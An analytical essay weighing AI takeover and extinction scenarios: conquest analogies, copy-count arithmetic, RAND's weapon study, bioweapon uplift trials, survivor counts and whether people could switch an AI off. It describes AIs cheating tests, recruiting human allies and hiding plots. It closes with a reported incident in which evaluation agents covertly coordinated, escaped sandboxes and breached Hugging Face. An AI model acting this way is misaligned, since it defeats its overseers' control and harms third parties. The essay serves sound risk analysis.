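Christiano's scenario follows much the same order in El Diario de Sonora's summary. An AI takes control of one company, spreads through the internet, absorbs other companies and recruits human allies, and its power snowballs until it has displaced humanity. He doesn't limit the scenario to existing technology. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he also expects AI to be able to create new kinds of weapons and commandeer robots.

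The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks many people doubt the snowballing. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he finds it plausible but lists ways it might stop after an AI has cheated on its tests. The AI might be satisfied with its high scores or decide that going further was too risky, or people might notice before the damage became irreversible. An AI that is already hostile is unlikely to be satisfied with high scores, but fear of failure might still hold it back, at least until it was stronger, and people might still catch it.

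### The comparison with the conquistadors

*Stuxnet, not Skynet* compares the AI to the Spanish conquistadors who overthrew the Aztec empire between 1519 and 1521. It argues that they brought down a delicate political order without doing anything magical. They had steel, gunpowder and better resistance to disease, and a series of ordinary battles and sieges was enough.

Hernán Cortés's conquest of the Aztecs is weaker evidence than it looks that a small, clever invader can win. He landed with only about 500 soldiers, but at least tens of thousands of fighters from Tlaxcala and other local enemies of the Aztecs made up most of the army that besieged the Aztec capital in 1521. Smallpox had reached the city the year before and killed the emperor Cuitláhuac within months of his taking the throne. Unlike software, the Spaniards also had bodies, so they could carry swords, live off the country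 and see it for themselves.

An AI would have to find substitutes for nearly all of this. Allies may be the easiest. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano expects a hostile AI to recruit people or "play off humans with conflicting goals". The Tlaxcalans show how well that can work. They joined Cortés to pursue their own quarrel, not to become subjects of the Spanish king. But they had fought the Spaniards first and seen what the Spaniards could do. Germs cannot infect an AI, which gives it an advantage like the Spaniards', but the smallpox arrived by accident, and an AI could not count on similar luck.

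In 2020 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published a LessWrong post that added Afonso de Albuquerque to the list of precedents. Albuquerque captured Goa, Malacca and Hormuz for Portugal in the early sixteenth century without the help of an epidemic, which is a good answer to the point about disease. His conquests also show the limits of what such a force could do, because the Portuguese held ports and forts along the coast and never conquered India.

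These men are famous because they won. In 1528, about 300 men marched into Florida under Pánfilo de Narváez, and four survived. We can't use a list of successful conquests to estimate how often a small force with better weapons succeeds.

The conquest did not wipe out the native people of Mexico either. Their numbers fell catastrophically over the following century, but more than a million people there still speak Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language. The Spaniards wanted labour and tribute, so they had a reason to keep people alive. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a few well-equipped strangers can take control of a society's future, but much weaker evidence that they could kill everyone.

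### How many copies could run

An AI could also copy itself, which Cortés could not do. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 Cold Takes essay by Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that numbers alone could make AI dangerous even if no single system were smarter than a person. Training a model takes far more computation than running it for a while, so whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same amount of computation to run a great many copies.

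If training takes *C* operations, and one copy uses *c* operations a second, the number of copies that could run for a year is

*N* = *C* / (*c* × 3.15 × 10⁷),

because a year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds. Karnofsky assumed 10³⁰ operations for training and 10¹⁴ a second for running. The result is about 317 million copies, which he rounds to several hundred million. That is more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population.

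Both inputs came from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that estimated the computation AI would need partly by comparison with the human brain. Karnofsky adjusted them, and Cold Takes discloses how. His figure for running each copy is about a tenth of the report's central estimate, and his training figure is about ten times the computation the report expected to be available in 2036. Lowering the training figure tenfold to 10²⁹ and raising the running figure tenfold to 10¹⁵ would leave only about 3 million copies.

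Karnofsky correctly notes that the report's central assumptions would give a higher number of copies than his own, because they imply that training a human-level AI takes more computation. The more computation the training takes, the more copies the AI's makers can run once they succeed, so an AI that needs less computation to train and arrives early would start with fewer copies.

The leading companies now publish very little about either input. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, which is 2,000 times less than Karnofsky's figure. Epoch has found that the computation used to train the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year. If that continued, training would reach 10³⁰ operations around 2030, but money or electricity could run out first.

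The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model, released in December 2024, to repeat the whole calculation. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter (one of the adjustable numbers in the model) for each token, or fragment of text, and producing a token takes two per active parameter. The computation spent on training could therefore produce three times as many tokens as the model learned from. V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training computation could produce about 44 trillion. A copy that writes 20 tokens a second produces about 630 million a year, so the same computation would run about 70,000 copies for a year.

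Those 70,000 copies are some 4,500 times fewer than Karnofsky's estimate. The gap is somewhat smaller than it looks, because DeepSeek trained V3 in about two months and the same chips could do roughly six times as much work in a year. A large company also owns many more chips than it uses for one model. But chips tend to work less efficiently when they run a model than when they train it. V3 is also far from superintelligent, so 70,000 copies of it would not threaten a small country.

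There could easily be hundreds of thousands of copies of a new model, but hundreds of millions would require much more computation than anyone is known to have used by 2025. Christiano expects computation to grow that much. According to BetaKit, he thinks that if recent progress is any guide, billions of AI systems could outperform the best humans at everything within four years.

Copies of one model share its blind spots, so a trick that fools one may fool them all, however many there are. They also have no bodies. Karnofsky answers this point on Cold Takes by comparing them to a huge and growing number of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He writes that we should worry about such people, and he is probably right. But they would have their own power stations, which we couldn't reach, while the copies would run in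 buildings that belong to humans. Karnofsky accepts that this makes things harder for the AIs, and suggests that they would first need a headquarters, such as land and servers that human allies bought for them.

### Time, cooperation and control of the machines

A takeover using ordinary machines would have to go unstopped for a few years. If the chance of exposure were 20 per cent each year, the plot would have about a one-in-three chance of staying hidden for five years. Exposure might not end it, though, because people could disagree about what they had found. Gibbs reports that Christiano warned that a person on the street might not be able to tell whether AI, the government or a technology company had caused the trouble.

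The need for time also fits badly with the most alarming forecasts. Christiano told Patel that there is perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and he put the risk of a takeover in that year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. But a superintelligence that arrived in 2027 would arrive before the economy was full of robots. It would have to wait while people built them, make do with hacking and human helpers, or invent something new. The claim that a takeover needs no new technology is therefore harder to defend for someone who expects one sooner.

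The AIs would also have to cooperate, or at least not report one another. Some skeptics hope that rival companies' systems would keep each other in check. Karnofsky replies that a balance between AIs is no protection if all of them have different goals from humans and are willing to work together, because the outcome then depends on the total strength of each side. That is true, but it assumes that the AIs would cooperate. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked together, but they all belonged to OpenAI. Nobody knows whether systems from rival companies or hostile governments would conspire, and a system that exposed a plot could greatly help its owner.

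The scenario's most important assumption is that people hand over the machines. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, quotes a version by Cotra, who investigated the Hugging Face incident. She suggests that rogue agents could gain control of an AI company, and could "seize hard power" if governments and militaries had come to depend on its systems. Steckler agrees that the 2026 break-ins are serious, but doubts that they are early signs of a military overthrow. He argues that seizing that kind of power is much harder than people in AI safety suggest. He thinks campaigners should concentrate on poorly controlled AI that already exists, especially in military settings, because many of the remedies would also reduce the larger risk.

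A commenter under *Stuxnet, not Skynet* said that the post had conceded the whole argument for regulating uses of AI rather than intelligence itself. In the post's story, one AI ends humanity with robot factories, killer drones and laboratories. The commenter argued that it could not do so if humans kept control of that equipment or if other AIs defended it. The commenter accepted that an AI might talk its way past any controls, that people might fail to identify the dangerous equipment in advance, and that all AIs might unite against us, but argued that none of this follows just because a set of numbers on a computer surpasses human intelligence.

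The commenter is right about this scenario, because a critic who says that ordinary machines are enough has also said which machines to guard. But that advice may be hard to follow. The same robot could load a lorry in peacetime and block a road in a war, so these robots become dangerous only when there are millions of them and the wrong software controls them. A country that keeps people in charge of every drone may also fear losing to one that does not. And to enforce a rule that no untrustworthy AI may run the machines, regulators would have to find out which AIs are trustworthy as well as inspect the equipment.

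### Whether those who warn of extinction owe a scenario

Khlaaf and Xing want to hear how a takeover would happen, while Soares thinks the details are irrelevant. He and Yudkowsky often explain this with chess. A beginner playing the best chess program can safely predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves.

A beginner knows a chess program will beat them because such programs have already beaten many people in games where both sides started with the same pieces. No superintelligence has ever competed against humanity, and the two would not start equal. Even a perfect chess player cannot win with only a king. To predict whether a superintelligence would win, we need to know what resources it would start with and which ones people would give it, not just that it would be more capable. Working through a specific scenario is one way to find out.

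In his CNA commentary, Walsh complains of an "annoying catch-22 paradox", in which only a superintelligence could tell us what a superintelligence would do. He orders his five scenarios from vaguest to most precise and says they also run from least to most probable, so the unknown method, "we'll never know", is the least probable. If that phrase means that AI kills us somehow, he has the order backwards, because it covers all the other ways AI might do it. If it means only a method that no human could think of, he may be right, but it is hard to see how anyone could estimate its probability.

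A story with more details has more ways to be wrong, like Winfield's chain with more links. But a skeptic who finds a flaw in one detail may have refuted only that story. Another commenter under *Stuxnet, not Skynet* suggested that such stories are exploratory engineering rather than forecasts. They describe what would be possible under stated assumptions, even when hardly anyone expects all the assumptions to hold.

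How much detail people owe depends on what they are claiming. One coherent story is enough to answer someone who finds an AI takeover inconceivable. A story is not enough for someone who says a takeover is likely, because they have to explain why exposure, rivalry and human control of the machines would usually fail to stop it. Christiano admits that no model or set of past cases can supply a probability, and that any estimate, including his own of even odds for the fastest path of development, is a subjective opinion. A skeptic who says a takeover could never happen has the hardest job, because they have to rule out routes that nobody has described yet.

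Researchers can test some of the steps towards extinction in advance, though not extinction itself. They can give AI systems from rival companies a chance to conspire and see whether any of them reports the others, or have one model secretly alter another and see whether the engineers notice. Soares may be right that nobody can predict how an AI would end humanity, but results like these would still show whether an AI was likely to reach the point where it could.

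## Whether any weapon could kill everyone

Even an AI that controlled armies and factories might not be able to kill everyone. People live in nearly every climate, on remote islands, aboard submarines and at research stations in Antarctica. A skeptic can therefore accept that a hostile AI could kill billions and still deny that it could cause human extinction.

People on both sides often blur this difference. AI researchers often state their fears as a "p(doom)", a personal guess at the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that some of them mean extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25 per cent. His employee Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent looks similar,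 but Hubinger meant the death of all humans. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found the same imprecision among skeptics and their opponents, and proposed that "existential risk" should mainly mean the risk of extinction.

Archer (2026), in *So AI Is Going to Kill Us All. How, Exactly?*, complains that people talk about killing billions, ending modern civilisation and wiping out the species as if these were the same thing. He finds it much easier to imagine AI helping to bring down civilisation, which he says humans could already do without AI. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a population that can no longer have children is not yet extinct, because extinction is complete only when the last person dies.

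### Counting the survivors

A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of the world's 8.3 billion people would leave 830,000 alive.

| Share of people killed | Survivors worldwide | Survivors in a city of one million |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 83 million | 10,000 |
| 99.99% | 830,000 | 100 |
| 99.9999% | 8,300 | 1 |

The expected number of survivors would fall below one only if each person's chance of surviving were less than one in 8.3 billion. No known disease is nearly that lethal.

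The number of people who survive a disease can depend far more on how many it never reaches than on how deadly it is. Suppose a disease kills 99.99 per cent of those it infects but misses one person in a hundred. About 822,000 people would survive infection, and another 83 million would never catch it, however deadly it was.

The survivors' prospects also depend on who they are and where they live. If 830,000 people survived because of some trait in their blood, a town of 10,000 would have about one survivor. These people would have to find one another and feed themselves, and many would fail. If the survivors were instead whole communities that the disease had missed, they would still have their families, farms and boats.

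Isolation has protected people from a pandemic before. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, the governor of American Samoa kept ships away, and the territory recorded no deaths from the disease. Neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people. But the governor had read news of the epidemic in time to act, and a community that isn't already cut off needs such a warning to survive by isolating itself.

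### The RAND study

In May 2025, Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that the team tried to disprove a skeptical hypothesis. The hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread.

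The team consisted of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of society as extinction. They examined three dangers that people commonly regard as threats to human existence: nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change.

They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Vermeer considers an AI that somehow launches all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People are too dispersed for the explosions to hit everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. Smoke from the fires would darken and cool the planet, but Vermeer writes that even attacks on the areas with the most fuel would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

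A disaster smaller than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs could still be large enough to kill us, so the comparison offers limited reassurance. Hardly any land animal heavier than about 25 kilograms survived the meteor, but those animals could not store grain, build heated shelters or fish with nets. Archer cites a study in Nature Food which estimated that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. That would still leave well over a billion alive. Neither RAND's analysis nor the famine study supports the belief that nuclear weapons could kill all human life, which the CNN report carried by Scripps News describes as the general understanding.

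Disease worried Vermeer's team more. They concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, and that an AI could help it spread quickly around the world. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to infect them or kill them in some other way. The researchers write that they could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but "cannot rule out the possibility" (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025).

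Ordinary climate change did not look like an extinction threat, because people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable for humans. The Sociable quotes Vermeer's team as calling this "a true extinction threat" and a potential refutation of their hypothesis, but the team also found it unclear how AI would play a key part in causing it.

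An AI would find it hard to release that much gas gradually without anyone noticing. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of a banned ozone-destroying gas had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. RAND's scenario would take well over 10,000 times that amount. In the scenario, the AI stockpiles the gas before releasing it, so monitoring stations would have nothing to detect beforehand, but the AI would have to hide an enormous stockpile and the factories that filled it. An AI that already ran the world's chemical industry would have much less to hide, so this route looks more like something an AI could do after taking power than a way of taking it.

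### Four requirements, and why an accident would not meet them

From the three scenarios, Vermeer's team drew up four things an AI would need in order to wipe out humanity:

1. It would need extinction as an objective.
2. It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
3. It would need to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed.
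4. It would need to keep running without human workers, because it would have more to do after society had begun to collapse.

The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. Vermeer still thinks somebody could plausibly build one with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

The requirements also explain why the team thought none of the scenarios could happen by accident. A pathogen that escaped from a laboratory might kill huge numbers of people, but nobody would then go looking for the communities it had missed. Nobody would make hundreds of millions of tonnes of a dangerous gas and conceal the work without intending to use it. The team thought that even a deliberate attempt to cause extinction through nuclear war would fail.

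This reasoning is convincing for the three scenarios, but RAND did not examine the possibility that an AI might deliberately cover the planet with machines without caring whether people survived. Their extinction would then be neither the AI's aim nor an accident in the usual sense.

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to reduce such risks, argues that RAND gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to nuclear war, disease and climate change. It also argues that the researchers had tried to predict the plans of something much more intelligent than themselves. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the study as proof that extinction is impossible. But several commenters under the post asked what else the AI would use. The Observatory's main answer was that an AI could take control first and kill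 people later, which does not identify another weapon.

The word "conclusively" in the hypothesis also favours the skeptic, because a scenario can be worth worrying about long before anyone can prove it would work. By the end, the team could not rule out one scenario and called another a true extinction threat, so its results are more worrying than its starting hypothesis. Vermeer still opposes halting AI, because people care a great deal about its benefits. He would rather cut nuclear arsenals, restrict the most potent gases and watch more closely for pandemics, which would make people safer whether or not AI ever became hostile.

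### The dispute over engineered disease

Pathogens get the most attention in this debate because they can multiply, so a small group could in principle do harm that would otherwise take an army. CNN asked several experts how an AI that can break into computers could go on to make a pathogen. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios about AI development, said, in the account carried by Scripps News, that researchers already ask AI which experiments to run. He found it easy to imagine a much smarter and more strategic system "tricking a human into building it and releasing it". Soares thought the AI might not need a person if it could use an automated biological laboratory.

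Xing compared the work to building a Lego model without instructions. The sequence, temperature and surroundings all have to be right, and one misplaced piece can ruin the result. If it were easy, he said, drug design would be easy too. He credits laws and supply controls with keeping chemical weapons rare, and he expects them to stop an AI from seizing or equipping a laboratory.

History partly supports him. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, its own laboratories and trained scientists, yet its attempts at biological weapons in the 1990s failed, and it killed 13 people in the Tokyo underground with a nerve agent instead. But drug design is also hard because a drug has to help patients without harming them, whereas a weapon does not have to be safe.

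Larsen's scenario avoids some of the supply controls, because a scientist at a real institute is already a lawful customer. But it is harder to keep secret, because a trained biologist is more likely than a courier to recognise a dangerous project. The AI would need someone skilled enough to do the work who either misunderstood its purpose or wanted the same result.

Neither Larsen's route nor Soares's automated laboratory would by itself solve the problem of isolated survivors. A tricked scientist might start a terrible pandemic, which would refute the claim that software cannot hurt anyone. To show that the pandemic would cause extinction, Larsen would also have to explain what would happen to people on islands, on ships and in remote settlements that closed themselves off.

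### A trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt tasks that modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used is not known to cause disease. They gave 77 people, chosen at random, access to the internet and the leading AI models, with the models' filters for dangerous requests turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

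Four of the people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of those without it (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person doesn't show whether AI helped or hindered. So few people finished that the trial was poor at detecting a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. They later calculated that, at the rates they saw, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36 per cent of the time.

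The people with AI did somewhat better on smaller measures. About 69 per cent of them kept cells alive and growing, compared with 55 per cent of the others, though that difference could also be due to chance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 recorded steps. After the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62.

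Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that beginners needed to see the work done. The models also often gave wrong answers on tasks involving DNA sequences. A superintelligence would presumably make fewer such mistakes, but it would still have to teach physical skills to a beginner. It might teach them better than the 2025 models did, for instance by asking to see what the person was doing. In the trial, 40 per cent of the participants with AI never sent it a picture.

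Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case. The trial tested mid-2025 models, and more capable ones have appeared since. But the trial was also easier than a real attempt would be, because participants were given a stocked laboratory and did the tasks separately instead of as one project. The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of 2025 did not give beginners the skills of a virologist. It is much weaker evidence about the plan Larsen describes, because a superintelligence would be a far better adviser and could choose an experienced scientist instead of a beginner.

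### Anthropic's thresholds

AI companies run their own tests for the same danger. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain known weapons and use them. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that Anthropic reworded CB-2 in 2026, in what the company called a clarification, so that a model now meets it only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists through the whole development of a new weapon.

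Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain biology tasks. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment published by a group called MCNAIR, explains that Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as having the abilities described in the lower threshold, but concluded that it had not reached the higher one, CB-2.

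The reviewers agree that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but they think the evidence is limited. Anthropic relied heavily on human experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three of them gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers suspect that the model had fewer resources than its human competitors in one automated test, which could make it look less able than it is. They found no sign that Anthropic had asked outsiders to check its conclusions about these weapons, although it had done so for other risks.

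A model could cross either threshold without being able to cause extinction, because a weapon that killed a few thousand people would count. The results describe only one model in September 2026, but a superintelligence would cross CB-2 almost by definition, since it would be better than the specialists. Anyone who grants that such an AI exists can't argue that it would lack the knowledge to kill everyone. They have to rely on the difficulty of the physical work, the controls on supplies and the likelihood that some people would survive.

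### Automated laboratories

Robots have done some laboratory work for decades. A British system called Adam planned and ran its own experiments on yeast genes in the 2000s. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University described Coscientist, which used GPT-4 to plan chemical reactions and carry them out with laboratory robots. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed tens of thousands of experiments for an automated laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by about 40 per cent. People still prepared the ingredients and loaded the machines.

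These laboratories weaken part of Xing's argument. Robots are good at repeating exact quantities and timings, which beginners tend to get wrong. Hong and colleagues list laboratory automation among the things that could make their findings out of date. But a machine built for one kind of experiment can't simply switch to another, and a biological project often needs somebody to work out what caused a strange result.

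An automated laboratory also has owners, suppliers and staff. A customer who sends it instructions over the internet does not control who enters or what supplies it holds, and the company can inspect an order before running it. The AI would have to deceive the company or take over its computers, and then make sure that the staff kept refilling the machines. This would require far fewer people than running a weapons factory, but the laboratories of 2026 are still some way from the one Soares imagines, where an AI makes new life forms without human help.

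### Combined attacks and the pursuit of survivors

Critics of the survivor arithmetic point out that an attacker could use more than one weapon, and RAND's researchers agree. The Sociable quotes them as saying that a capable enemy might realistically use several methods, and that a disease might not need to be more than 99 per cent lethal if nuclear weapons followed it. They also warn that the survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

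If two attacks each killed 99 per cent of the people alive at the time, and surviving the first made nobody more likely to survive the second, 830,000 people would remain. After five such attacks, the expected number of survivors would be less than one.

But the people who are hardest to kill would make up more and more of the survivors, so repeating similar attacks would become less and less effective. Suppose that 1 per cent of people live somewhere so remote that each attack kills only half of them, while it kills about 99.5 per cent of everyone else. The first attack still kills 99 per cent of the world's population, but two attacks leave about 21 million people alive, 25 times as many as if each attack had killed 99 per cent of those left. After five attacks, about 2.6 million people are still alive.

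The attacker would do better if a later attack reached the places that earlier ones had missed, or if the survivors of the first had become weaker. But later attacks would be harder to launch, because missiles, aircraft and ships need crews, fuel and communications, and the first attack might destroy many of these. An AI could prepare everything beforehand, but more preparation would give people more to discover.

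An AI could also hunt down the survivors, though this would again require machines in the field. Suppose 830,000 people remain and the machines kill half of those still alive each year. The expected number of survivors falls below one after about 20 years. If the machines kill 5 per cent a year, it takes about 266 years, or more than 600 if births also add 3 per cent a year, as they have in some fast-growing countries. Even these figures may be too low, because the last few people would probably be the hardest to find.

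During all that time, machine hunters would need fuel or electricity, spare parts and places to be repaired. Human hunters could do the work if the AI deceived them or promised to spare them, but it would eventually have to kill them too. The Existential Risk Observatory reports that RAND's researchers thought the disease scenario would require widespread robots capable of general work. A commenter under its post thought existing drones might already be good enough. Those drones seem inadequate for a search lasting decades, since most military drones still need people to charge and launch them.

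Archer replies that robots need steel, batteries, chips, mines and power stations, all of which people can attack, and his list of remedies includes "Blow up the factory". That would be good advice against an AI that announced its hostility before building an army, but it is less useful if people have bought the robots themselves and rely on them. Another RAND paper, on robotics, warns that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. The factories would then belong to ordinary companies, and nobody would have a reason to destroy them until it was too late. But such robots are not yet in use by the million, and the report carried by Scripps News notes that Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his own deadlines for selling his humanoid robot, Optimus.

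### Lost habitat and lost control

Soares thinks an AI could kill everyone without hunting people down. He told CNN that if escaped AIs could achieve their goals better by running more computers, and had no reason to preserve a place for humans, they would transform the world into something "that we cannot survive". A changed climate or atmosphere could reach people in every hiding place at once, so the percentages in the survivor table would no longer support the skeptic's argument.

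However, this would take more machines than any other route. People use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. If machines produced heat equal to a tenth of that sunlight, using a source other than sunlight such as nuclear fusion, they would need about 600 times as much energy as humanity uses today. They would warm the planet by at least 6 degrees Celsius, and probably much more. Even then, some people might survive near the poles.

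An economy that grew by 3 per cent a year would take more than 200 years to increase its energy use 600 times, while one that doubled every year would take a little over nine. Soares's argument therefore depends on robots that can build factories and power plants and use them to make more robots, which he describes as "a new mechanical life form". If such machines existed and people could not stop them, it would be easy to believe that they could cause human extinction as a side effect. Machines could also ruin the habitat without producing so much heat, by occupying farmland or polluting the air, but they would have to do this nearly everywhere, and people would see it happening.

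The Existential Risk Observatory makes a different objection, that an AI does not need to kill many people to take power. It points out that the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 per cent of the population. The Observatory argues that once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

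The Dutch surrender after the bombing of Rotterdam is a poor guide to how few people an attacker must kill to conquer a country. German troops had already invaded the Netherlands and were fighting in the city, and Germany threatened to bomb other towns. Later in the war, German bombing killed more than 40,000 civilians in Britain, which did not surrender. One reason for the difference is that Germany had an army on the ground in the Netherlands but not in Britain, and an AI would need something to take that army's place.

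The wider argument is stronger than the example. An AI that ruled with unlimited time would not need a weapon that kills 99.99 per cent of people at once, because it could prevent people from having children or close off the remote places one by one. A commenter under the Observatory's post complained that talk of control changes the question, because RAND had asked only about extinction. The commenter is right, and the possibility of disempowerment does not refute RAND's findings about any particular weapon. But if people lost control for good, it would be little comfort that no single weapon could have killed them all. Their survival would then depend on whether the AI wanted them dead, and it might not bother to kill them if it had nothing left to fear from them.

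Controlling people could also take fewer machines than hunting them down or destroying their habitat. After the Netherlands surrendered to Germany, most Dutch civil servants stayed in their jobs, and a fairly small number of German officials supervised them. An AI might govern through existing police forces and ministries in the same way. It would need robots or loyal soldiers wherever people refused to obey, and many more of them if it decided to kill the people doing its work.

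## Whether people could switch it off

An AI could do none of this if people first turned off the computers it runs on. A physicist who helped set up the University of Surrey's AI institute makes this argument in *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, a September 2026 essay in Live Science. He points out that AI depends on electricity, cooling, specialised chips, networks and technicians, all of them scarce and often fragile. He writes that in most scenarios the machine stops if people cut the power, disable the cooling or disconnect the network.

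People would not have to outthink an AI to switch it off. Even the best chess program cannot make another move once someone unplugs the computer. Sienicki and Sienicki grant that shutdown is a practical and effective safeguard in many settings. When a model runs on known machines, its owner can disconnect it, withdraw its permissions or turn off the hardware.

According to their paper, switching off an AI works only if somebody notices the danger in time and finds every copy of the AI that matters. Whoever has the authority to act must also be able to isolate the machines running those copies, and people must be able to do without whatever the machines were doing.

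Meeting one of these conditions well can make up for meeting another poorly. People who don't know which computers are running a hostile AI can turn off every computer that might be, although a wider shutdown costs more and more owners have to agree to it. People also don't have to understand the danger first, because automatic limits can cut a system off as soon as something looks wrong.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

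The best test of these conditions so far is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. To measure how well its models could attack computer systems, OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards and put each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that for 198 of the 898 tasks, none of its models had ever produced a correct answer. Agents that got stuck began to look for answers elsewhere and guessed that Hugging Face might have them.

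The agents coordinated through a message board they had improvised inside one of OpenAI's internal services. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days working at OpenAI before reporting on the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. According to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, their review found that about 1,200 agents had used the board, although OpenAI had tried to keep them apart, and that about 700 of these joined the attack.

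The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows that its staff had several chances to stop the agents earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' activity, and they decide that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After the agents overload the internal service, OpenAI takes it offline and cancels their credentials |
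| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents build a new message board and get back onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests, and it connects its agents with the attack |

People at OpenAI noticed something wrong at least three times before the attack, but nobody connected what they had noticed. The staff who investigated the June alert had already found the message board, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage either did not know about it or did not see why it mattered. OpenAI had a working off switch throughout and had very little to lose by stopping a test, yet it did not contain the agents until 23 days after deciding that the test could continue.

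A skeptic can reasonably call this carelessness and expect companies to learn from it. OpenAI now plans to pause some activity whenever its staff can't quickly explain a security alert, so they will no longer need to prove that an alert is serious before they act. The rule will also produce false alarms, and people who have stopped many harmless tests may become reluctant to stop the next one.

The journalist Jesse Singal, in *Will AI Kill You?*, writes that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it. OpenAI says that its own alert on 19 July started the investigation, and that it contacted Hugging Face the next day about stolen credentials. But Hugging Face had announced the attack three days before that alert, so in both accounts Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI, the owner of the agents.

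Hugging Face had also stopped the attack on its own systems by then, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged when it disclosed its role on 21 July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the weakness the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing credentials. It did this without knowing which model was involved, so a victim can sometimes defend itself without finding the AI. But the agents were still running at OpenAI, and between 13 and 19 July they returned to its network and gained full control of one of its research clusters.

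Once OpenAI acted, it stopped the agents quickly. It ended the tests, blocked them from running again, and at first cut off all outgoing connections from the research environment. OpenAI's account of the containment mentions no attempt by the agents to resist it. Every agent depended on OpenAI's own computers, so staff didn't need to find them one at a time. If they had needed to find all 1,200 that way, with a 99.9 per cent chance of finding each, they would have had only about a 30 per cent chance of finding them all.

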